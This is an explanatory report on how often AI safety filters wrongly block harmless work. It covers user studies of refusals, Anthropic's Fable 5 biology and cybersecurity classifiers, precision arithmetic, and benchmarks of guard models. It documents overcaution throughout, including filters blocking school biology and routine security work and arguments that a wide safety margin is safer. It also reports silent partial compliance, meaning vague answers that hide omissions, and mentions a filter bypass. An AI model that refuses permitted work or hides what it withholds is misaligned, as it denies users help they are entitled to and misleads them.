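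The researchers compared a full answer with four alternatives: a direct refusal with no reason, an explained refusal, a redirection to related information, and partial compliance. Partial compliance is their term for a vague, general answer that never mentions leaving anything out. The table gives average ratings, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
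|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Compared with a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation raised the transparency rating by about 1.5 points but reduced frustration by only about half a point, apparently because people were still annoyed at not getting an answer. The participants' supposed motives made almost no difference to their ratings, although the researchers couldn't check how seriously people played a malicious role.

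Partial compliance did best of the four alternatives, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it. But like Anthropic's hidden safeguard, it gives the user a deliberately limited answer without saying so. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave a reason, though they rated each answer right after reading it, without learning what the chatbot had held back. The reaction to Fable 5 suggests that people may feel differently once they find out, especially if they depend on the answers for their work.

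Explanations may also lose their effect with repetition. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States an AI's responses to 18 questions. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of them, depending on the group. None of the refusals were related to safety. Some groups saw refusals without a reason, and others were told that the AI couldn't find enough information or had found conflicting information.

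With two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants in the four-refusal groups saw each of the two reasons twice, so they may have tired of the wording as well as the refusals. An agent that repeatedly triggers the same filter during a long task could have a similar effect on its user.

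Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When an AI refused some questions, they rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused, so a provider can't count on occasional refusals to earn its users' trust.

#### From refusals to filter blocks

A filter often gives users less information than any of these refusals did. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the researchers received only an error, which they describe as "in some ways a maximally bare refusal". The closest equivalent in Zheng and colleagues' experiment is the direct refusal, which had the worst ratings.

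Li and colleagues also found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. They warn that this can make people feel shamed or provoked, though they did not test this on users. A filter's explanation can have the same fault. Someone repairing their own shop may resent being told that the request "could enable cyber harm".

The experiments provide less evidence about fallback, where the user still gets an answer, or about agents, where a block can waste hours of work. Evidence on these cases comes mainly from individual reports. The Understanding AI article reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Such reports show that a mistake happened, but not how often mistakes happen, because people seldom write about the many requests that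 go through without trouble.

### Verified access

In Zheng and colleagues' study, people preferred a full answer over every alternative. A verified-access programme can provide full answers by removing certain filters for users who show a legitimate need. Verification supplies information about who is asking, which a classifier usually lacks.

Anthropic announced programmes of this kind when it launched Fable 5. The biology programme was to start with a small number of researchers from various life science organisations. For cybersecurity, the company planned to let organisations apply for access to Mythos 5, but its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said there was no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and companies.

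Some developers find the conditions unreasonable. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a November blog post, describes its author asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in a product he works on. The agent found a weakness that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work.

He could have applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. By his account, applicants have to wait several business days, provide an identity card or passport, and give up any exemption they have from Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic may still turn them down. Instead, he used GLM 5.3, a model with openly available weights, on servers in the European Union. It confirmed the weakness, helped him fix it and checked the result.

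He objects partly on privacy grounds. He worries that his identity documents could leak, and that a company that gives up its exemption also exposes its intellectual property. The storage condition may matter little to Fable 5 users, whose traffic Anthropic already keeps for 30 days, but it matters more on models where customers can have an exemption. The delay is a problem on any model, because a developer needs to know the same day whether a newly published attack on a common component works on their own product.

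He also argues that criminals don't apply for permission, since they can use open models with the safeguards removed. This argument is strong in his own case, because an open model could find and fix the weakness, so blocking Claude didn't keep a dangerous ability from anyone. It is weaker for the most difficult attacks, such as turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits, which open models may not yet be able to do. A filter that distinguished between the two kinds of work could inconvenience far fewer people.

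An identity check is also limited, because a passport shows who the applicant is but not whether they own the website they want to test. The check mainly makes misuse easier to trace and discourages people who would rather stay anonymous. A security company that does this work every day may find a few days' wait and some paperwork worthwhile. A developer who runs into the filter a few times a year has much less reason to apply, and may switch to another model.

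## What counts as a false positive

A false positive is a flag on content that a filter should have allowed. This can mean content that the developer's rule was not meant to cover, or any harmless content, even if the rule was meant to cover it.

The two meanings give different results when a developer deliberately writes a broad rule. At launch, Fable 5's filters covered most requests about biology and chemistry. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection among giraffes after a change that favours the tallest. The test counts these blocks as false positives because the questions were harmless, but the filter applied the rule correctly each time. A critic could therefore report a false-positive rate of 100%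 on school biology, while Anthropic could report 0% from the same results.

If the filter blocked the giraffe question today, that would be a false positive in both senses, because Anthropic changed the rule in August to allow educational biology.

Anthropic uses both meanings in its August announcement. It first describes false positives as cases where classifiers fire on "out-of-scope content", which is the rule-based meaning. Near the end, it also applies the term to low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which it blocks deliberately.

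How much a filter appears to improve depends on which definition of false positive is used. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. Allowing these requests removes many false positives if the term means harmless requests that were blocked, even if the classifier is no more accurate than it was. It removes none if the term means requests blocked in error under the old rule, since that rule prohibited them. The 60% reduction comes from both the new rule and a better classifier, and readers can't tell how much each contributed.

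### An honest researcher

The giraffe question is harmless no matter who asks it, but the answers to some requests would be dangerous if given to someone who wanted to cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

Suppose 10,000 people send the same question about growing a pathogen, and one of them is planning an attack. A classifier that receives only the text has to give all 10,000 the same score, so it can stop the attacker only by also stopping 9,999 honest researchers. More training can't change this, because the texts are identical.

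Those 9,999 flags are false positives if "harm" means what each person intends to do, but correct if it means what the answer would enable anyone who had it to do. A researcher will naturally think of the first meaning, and a developer of the second.

Whether a flag is a false positive can depend on who sent the request. OpenAI gives the example of a request to write a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 users get a cybersecurity flag or an offer of defensive help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. The example shows a separate response for users in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Under this rule, flagging an honest but unverified researcher is not a false positive.

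The flag message suggests rephrasing the request "if this seems wrong", while OpenAI's help centre says that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. The two statements are compatible because the help centre describes the rule, and the message concerns a classifier that can misapply it. If rewording the same request removes the flag, the classifier must have been wrong about one of the two versions.

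Sometimes a rule is too unclear to tell whether a flag was a false positive under it. Patro's request to rewrite his RNA analysis program in another programming language was harmless, so the flag was a false positive by the standard of harm. It was also a false positive under the rule if software engineering for biologists doesn't count as "related to" biology.

### A quotation

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who calls a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" uses the phrase, while someone who replies that this description is inaccurate only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers could tell the difference. Its dataset pairs each hateful or false statement with a reply that disputes it and often repeats some of its words.

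GPT-4, the best model tested, wrongly labelled 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. The researchers also asked it separately whether each reply used the offending language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mislabelled 15.8% of the replies for which it answered that question incorrectly, compared with 4.5% of those for which it answered correctly. The models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current filters.

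*TRACE* (2026), a study of safety checks on long agent tasks, attributes most false positives to security-related words such as "webshell" that the checks mistook for violations. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a filter that checks an agent's individual steps and reports a manual review of 307 of the filter's false positives. In about a quarter of them, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely.

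Rules often exempt criticism. TikTok's ban on harassment, for example, excludes "non-harassing counter speech". A flag on exempt criticism is therefore a false positive in both senses, and the developer can't defend it as policy. Criticism can make a quoted insult harmless, but it doesn't make quoted instructions, such as a bomb recipe, any less usable.

### The case for a safety margin

Anthropic's diagram of its biology filter arranges content along a line from clearly benign requests, through dual-use work, to clearly harmful requests. The filter's boundary is partway into the benign section, and the safety margin is the stretch between that boundary and the dual-use work. The August update narrowed this margin.

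One reason for a margin is that attackers disguise their requests as ordinary research to make them look more benign. If the filter's boundary lay exactly where dual-use work begins, a slight disguise could get a request past it. With a margin, the attacker has to disguise the request so heavily that the answer may no longer be useful.

Anthropic was also unsure where dangerous help begins. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could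 also help someone design a dangerous virus.

The third reason is that, according to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Compared with no release, a biologist whose questions go to an older model loses nothing, and everyone else gains. This is a good argument for a temporary margin, but it weakens the longer the margin lasts, because the fair comparison is then with the better filter the company could have built in the meantime.

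### Objections to the margin

In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post written soon after the launch, an anonymous biologist argues that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims a technology is unusually dangerous. Nearly all technology is dual-use, so calling something dual-use isn't enough to justify restricting it. Anthropic relies on its own tests of biological risk, and outsiders can't inspect the inputs, the settings or the model's answers.

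The biologist examined a biology benchmark that Anthropic had made available and reports several errors. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. These errors are a reason to want outside review of the risk tests, but only indirect evidence that the risk tests are wrong, since Anthropic may have prepared those more carefully.

The post also argues that slow laboratory work limits biology more than a shortage of intelligence does. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear gradually, and companies could respond as they appear instead of blocking a whole science in advance. But if the post is right, the margin also does less harm, because researchers lose less when they have to use a weaker model.

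Another objection is that a margin makes a classifier's mistakes hard to identify, because a developer can describe any harmless block as deliberate. If the blocks do come from a margin around dangerous subjects, they should become more common as questions get closer to the danger. In the exam-question test, the filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology. With so few questions the difference could be chance, but the result looks more like a ban on biology as a whole than a margin around its dangerous parts.

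Anthropic says the August classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If so, Anthropic later decided it could safely allow most of the requests the old filter diverted. But it has not published the recall of either version, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gave up.

### A million exchanges

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, how large the false-positive problem looks depends on which rate a company reports. Suppose a filter with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate checks a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It produces 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 91% of its flags are false.

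| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Flag rate | 1,095 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.11% |
| False-positive rate | 1,000 ÷ 999,900 | 0.1% |
| Precision | 95 ÷ 1,095 | 8.7% |

The filter looks almost error-free by the first two figures, but by the third, more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. The flag rate and the false-positive rate would differ more on a subject with more harmful traffic.

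The balance between correct and false flags follows a simple formula:

Correct flags ÷ false flags = (recall ÷ false-positive rate) × (harmful exchanges ÷ harmless exchanges)

In the example, this is 950 × (100 ÷ 999,900), or about 0.095. The first factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the filter is to flag a harmful exchange than a harmless one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, shows that if 1% of cases are positive, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be correct. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio must be at least 9,999.

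Increasing recall to 100%, so that the filter caught all 100 harmful exchanges, would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half of the flags to be correct at 95% recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0095%, roughly a tenth of what it was.

The example also makes favorable assumptions about the filter's accuracy. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a trained safety classifier caught only 40% of unsafe content when researchers set its threshold to allow a 1% false-positive rate. When the classifier reasoned before answering, it caught only 13.8% at the same false-positive rate, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

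Low precision can still be acceptable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper about defences against AI-assisted fraud, notes that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm prompts a phone call to confirm a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, since developers rarely know the true rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text filter, reports precision for harmful shares of 1%, 5% and 10%. In the example above, precision would be about 49% if one exchange in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 10,000.

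Precision also depends on what counts as a false positive. If 900 of the 1,000 false flags fall within the developer's deliberate safety margin, 995 of the 1,095 flags are correct under the developer's rule. Precision is then 91% instead of 8.7%.

The false-positive rate depends on which harmless content the developer tests. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues also tested the classifiers on chemistry questions from two benchmarks. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of those from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. The GPQA figure is the most informative of the three for a chemist.

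### Requests, sessions and users

A company can count false positives per request, per session or per user. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month, with 20 requests in each session, and a filter wrongly flags 200 of the 200,000 requests. The table compares two ways those flags might be spread across sessions and users.

| | One flag each for 200 users | All flags on ten users |
|---|---:|---:|
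| Requests wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sessions affected | 2% | 0.5% |
| Users affected | 20% | 1% |
| Affected users' sessions interrupted | 1 in 10 | 5 in 10 |

In the second column, ten users each get four false flags in each of five sessions. The rates per session and per user look better than in the first column, but those ten people can hardly use the product. They might all be biologists or security engineers, so an average over all users is a poor guide for someone in one of those professions.

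Anthropic's figure of less than 5% for Fable 5 was a share of sessions, while the 0.03% that Fortune (2026) reported for the restriction on AI development was a share of traffic. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how long sessions are and how flags cluster within them. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, points out that a chat session may contain little more than one request, while an agent's session can include hundreds of tool calls. The share of sessions flagged could therefore be far higher than 5% for people who mainly run long tasks.

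Flags can also accumulate on an account. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to some of its models if suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold. If a company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole company may lose access. A handful of false flags on one engineer's requests could then affect hundreds of colleagues whose own requests the filter never flagged.

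### A task with 200 steps

If errors are independent, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step has about an 18% chance of raising at least one false flag during a 200-step task (1 − 0.999^200).

The same arithmetic applies to agents' own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent with 99% accuracy per step has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

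Errors are usually not independent, because whatever made one step look suspicious tends to be present at the next. For example, an agent repairing a security tool may find the word "webshell" in every file it opens. The agent also resends the earlier conversation with each request, so the filter checks the same passage repeatedly.

Suppose 1% of tasks contain such material, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of the steps in those tasks and none in other tasks. The average false positive rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of tasks have a false flag, instead of 18%. Nearly every task with such material is flagged, about 20 times on average.

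The figure that assumes false flags are independent is close to the worst case. At 0.1% per step, 200 steps produce an average of 0.2 false flags per task, so at most 20% of tasks can have one. If false flags cluster, fewer tasks are interrupted, but each is much harder to finish because a retry will probably be flagged again.

Studies of agents' own errors show similar clustering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which, after one tool call departed from the expected sequence, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated how often agents completed longer stretches of a simulated task without error. These results concern agents rather than filters, but a filter that repeatedly checks overlapping text should be at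 least as likely to repeat its mistakes.

A developer can avoid assuming independence by measuring whole tasks. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for controlling the risk of agents' errors, treats each run as a single unit. The equivalent measure for a filter would be the share of harmless tasks it interrupted at least once.

### Who decides the label

When false positives are measured against the classifier's rules, the developer decides what counts as one, because it writes the rules. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and tested the result. This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but it means that Anthropic both defines the errors and reports how often they occur.

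If a false positive means flagging something harmless, someone has to judge whether each case is harmful, and people often disagree. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unethical behaviour by agents, had human annotators rate agent runs from 0 to 5. Their agreement score was 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Researchers often have language models judge answers because there are too many for people to read. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two such judges sort the answers of 21 models into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. They used these labels to calculate each model's over-refusal rate (the share of benign prompts it refused) and harmful compliance rate (the share of toxic prompts it answered unsafely).

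The two judges' results for over-refusal had a correlation of 0.990. They gave Llama 3.1 8B over-refusal rates of 8.61% and 8.71%. For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356, and the same model scored 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave indirect help or mixed help with warnings.

One of the researchers also checked 50 cases described as disagreements and agreed with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. Those numbers can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50, so the check is weak evidence for preferring either judge.

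The high agreement on over-refusal covers only whether a response was a refusal, because the benchmarks had already labelled each prompt as benign or toxic. The judges did not have to decide whether a prompt should be refused, which is the disputed question in the giraffe and vaccine cases.

Two other studies found the same pattern. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the original one on 94% to 95% of refusals but on only 85% to 91% of answers to harmful requests. But changing the judge moved the main result by at most 0.65 percentage points, so disagreement about individual answers does not always affect an overall rate much. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges assessed translations and summaries of criminal court texts, which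 often have to describe terrible things. They agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals, but could not consistently tell whether a model had toned down the text.

A refusal can be hard to classify. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxins and 7% of the benign sequences. Counting refusals as hazard warnings, instead of excluding them, changed the measured recall by a factor of about ten. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected a benign sequence because it contained invalid characters. *BioFirewall* did not count this as a false alarm because the model had made no claim about danger.

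Language models that judge harmfulness may be least reliable when someone is trying to fool them. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites research in which such judges performed close to chance on material from simulated attacks. If a developer uses one to measure how many attacks a filter misses, the result may reflect the judge's errors more than the filter's performance.

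## How often deployed filters block harmless work

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said that, in early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The other sessions, fewer than 5%, include both correct flags and mistakes. Because Anthropic published the figure on launch day, it presumably came from customers who had the model before the public did, and their work may have differed from the public's.

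The figure applied to the public product for only about three days. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity filter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but didn't say by how much.

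### An outside test with exam questions

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's traffic, but they can send Fable 5 harmless questions and count the blocks. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a little-known author, did this in June 2026 with the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU. A script asked the model each question in a fresh Claude Code session and requested only the letter of the right answer. The script recorded either an answer or an error message about the usage policy, so nobody had to judge what counted as a block.

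| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 |

The blocked questions included one about which senses respond to chemicals and one about infrared spectroscopy, a standard way of studying the structure of molecules.

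The overall block rate was 36%, but it depends on the author's choice of subjects, half of which were in biology, chemistry or medicine. The rate would have been 0% for philosophy alone and 100% for school biology alone. The results for single subjects are more informative, although 15 questions allow only rough estimates. Eight blocks out of 15 are consistent with a true rate of about 27% to 79%, and 15 out of 15 with any rate above about 78%. Even zero blocks in 45 questions is consistent with a rate of up to 8%, which would be far too high for ordinary use. These 95% confidence intervals assume a random sample, but the author took the first 15 questions in each subject.

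The test also covers only one client and one version of the filter. In Anthropic's own chat apps, an Opus model would have answered after a flag, but in this client the user got only an error. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on the launch filter, because the company has since replaced it.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so neither the wording of the questions nor Claude Code explains the blocks. Test results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 also make it unlikely that Fable 5 itself declined to answer. With the production filters off, Anthropic sent its models harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas. Fable 5 declined 0.01% of them through the API and 0.59% on claude.ai, where the model also receives standing instructions about safety. Fable 5.1 declined 0% and 0.34%, respectively. When Fable doesn't answer a harmless question,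 a filter has therefore most likely blocked it.

### A low average and a high rate in one subject

Anthropic's figure of under 5% and the 100% for school biology can both be right, because most people use Fable 5 for things other than school biology. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 10,000 sessions.

| Subject of the session | Sessions | Interrupted by a filter | Share interrupted |
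|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyday biology and health | 270 | 270 | 100% |
| Professional biology | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Computer security | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 420 | 4.2% |

The filter interrupts every biology session, but only 3% of sessions are about biology. A biology teacher would find the product useless, even though a novelist might never see a fallback.

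By the same reasoning, if the launch filter interrupted every session about biology, then fewer than 5% of the sessions in Anthropic's early data were about biology.

Tests with more science questions will trigger the filters more often on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly in science. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because neither firm tested a sample of users' sessions.

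The share of sessions interrupted can also fall because the people interrupted most often leave. If the people behind the 300 biology sessions in the table moved to another company's model, the share would fall from 4.2% to 1.2% without any change to the filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of its filters, but one founder's account can't show how many people left.

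### The August biology update

On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier that had blocked the giraffe question. It had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules.

Anthropic said the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing, across all its products. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which is now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Fable 5 therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

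The 85% is also an average, and it hides a difference between students and researchers. In the invented example, an 85% cut would reduce the 300 interrupted biology sessions to 45. If Anthropic still diverted all 30 sessions of professional research, only 15 of the 45 would be about everyday biology, down from 270. Students and patients would see about 94% fewer interruptions, while researchers would see no improvement.

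Anthropic described the 85% differently in September, saying that the new filter fires that much less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which excludes professional work. On that reading, the filter in the example would still interrupt about 40 of the 270 everyday sessions, along with all 30 professional ones, and total biology fallbacks would have fallen by about three-quarters. The difference from 85% is small here, but it would be large if researchers had accounted for half of the original fallbacks.

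A percentage drop also doesn't show how many fallbacks remain. Apparently nobody has tested the new filter on the 120 exam questions. The virology results would be hard to predict, because Anthropic now allows educational biology but still diverts virology. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task while Anthropic was adjusting the filter. Such complaints show where the filter failed, but they can't be used to calculate how often it fails.

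### Harmless security work

Anthropic has published a fuller account of what it intends to block in cybersecurity. When it brought Fable 5 back in July, it sorted security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until it can limit access to known users |
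| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching | Allow |

A block in the benign category is a mistake by almost any definition, and Anthropic calls such blocks likely false positives. Blocks on low-risk work are harder to classify. If a filter stopped a security engineer from scanning their own company's public servers for weaknesses, the engineer would probably consider the block a mistake, while Anthropic would count it as part of the safety margin.

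When Fable launched, security specialists reported that its filter blocked work Anthropic would later list as benign. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Matt Suiche said that a request to "write secure code" triggered the filter.

The exam test, by contrast, found no blocks in 15 questions on computer security. This is probably because exam questions ask about concepts, while Palmiotti and Suiche were asking the model to do security work. A filter can allow questions about a field but block harmless work in it, so a test made up of exam questions can miss most of these blocks.

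#### Tests of Fable 5.1

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic measured how often the filter blocked real defensive work. It used a mix of cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A language model applied Anthropic's policy to identify purely defensive sessions, such as those about secure coding, fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Anthropic then compared the share of these sessions that each model's filter would block.

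Anthropic's chart shows that Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of the defensive sessions than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes the remaining gap to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

Fable 5's own traffic could have made its filter look better than it was, because security engineers who kept running into the filter may have stopped bringing the model this kind of work. Using older models' traffic avoids this problem, but people may give Fable 5 longer and harder tasks than they gave Opus 4.7, and long tasks give a filter more chances to make a mistake.

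The labelling probably makes the results look better too. A session counted only if the language model judged it purely defensive, so sessions that mixed routine patching with more ambiguous work, where a filter is most likely to go wrong, were excluded. The rates also apply only to defensive security work, and a programmer who rarely touches security should expect far fewer blocks.

Anthropic also ran a separate test on finding vulnerabilities, in which a language model graded the traffic. Fable 5.1's filter blocked fewer searches through source code than Fable 5's and about as many as Opus 5's. Part of the improvement over Fable 5 comes from the new rule that allows such searches. The test on defensive coding is better evidence that the classifier itself improved, because Anthropic had already listed secure coding and patching as benign in July.

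A looser threshold could also have reduced blocks on defensive coding, while causing the filter to miss more attacks. Anthropic's test of harmful requests is somewhat reassuring, since Fable 5.1's filter flagged essentially all of them. But the filter may still have become worse at catching attacks harder than those in the test.

#### What the 60% refers to

In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the new cybersecurity filter produces 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. These are different measures, because an intervention can be correct. If the old filter intervened ten times and six of those interventions were mistakes, cutting the mistakes alone by 60% would leave 6.4 interventions, a drop of only 36%. Both figures can be 60% only if nearly all of the old interventions were mistakes or if the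 correct ones fell by a similar amount, perhaps because Anthropic now allows some of the work it used to block.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the new filter with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably means the version that had flagged more harmless coding since July. If that version made 50% more mistakes than the launch version, a 60% cut would leave Fable 5.1 only 40% below the launch level. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so the change more than reversed the July increase.

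Two months later, Fable 5.2 still had strong filters on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that "many queries" on these subjects go to less capable models, but does not give the share. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 in most of Anthropic's applications, and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. A false positive may therefore worsen the answer more in cybersecurity than in biology.

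### Guard models on harmless text that looks dangerous

Researchers can test a guard model more thoroughly than outsiders can test Fable's filters, because they can run it themselves on any text. To measure overblocking, they usually choose harmless text that resembles something dangerous.

Kavumba and colleagues ran nine streaming filters on harmless answers from XSTest, whose wording overlaps heavily with that of unsafe requests. The filters wrongly flagged between 4.5% and 7.1% of the answers. The smallest models did worst. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 7.1%, and the smallest StreamGuard flagged 6.3%. Agent developers have good reason to choose a small, cheap model when they need dozens of checks per task.

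Qwen3Guard-Stream has a "strict" setting and a "loose" one, which should flag less. On XSTest, however, the largest version wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless answers on the loose setting and 4.6% on the strict one. The difference is small enough that it may be chance, but switching to "loose" would not have reduced false positives on this material.

Other tests in the same study suggest that the right setting depends on whose labels the deployer accepts. The table gives F1 scores for the mid-sized version of Qwen3Guard-Stream on two sets of user messages.

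| Setting | ToxicChat | Aegis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict | 73.0% | 85.9% |
| Loose | 81.7% | 75.5% |

The loose setting is clearly better on ToxicChat and the strict one on Aegis. Kavumba and colleagues think the loose versions probably lead on ToxicChat because the people who labelled its messages used a different standard for what to flag than the people who trained the filter. Some of what looks like overblocking on one benchmark would then count as correct flagging on another.

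Other tests gave much higher rates. For example, Wang and colleagues measured 28.4% for a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the rate for Li and Zhan's OutGuard was 58% on XSTest questions. Most of these tests deliberately collected difficult cases, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, though it covered a much rarer subject. A benchmark of difficult cases is useful for comparing filters, or for estimating what someone who works with such material every day will experience.

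### Languages, dialects and groups

A filter's error rate can also vary with how people write. A filter trained mostly on standard English may misclassify slang, a regional dialect or another language, just as the early TOXICITY model misclassified comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

Readers can learn almost nothing about differences between languages from the figures for Fable. The exam questions were in English, and Anthropic did not break down the 85% or the 60% by language. Anthropic tested the model's own refusals in seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), but it combined the results into one rate for each model and ran the test without the production filters.

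A combined rate can hide large differences between languages. If each of the seven languages had the same number of prompts and Fable 5 made all its mistakes in one of them, the 0.59% rate on claude.ai would mean a rate of about 4% in that language and zero in the other six. The mistakes are probably spread more evenly, but the combined rate is consistent with either case.

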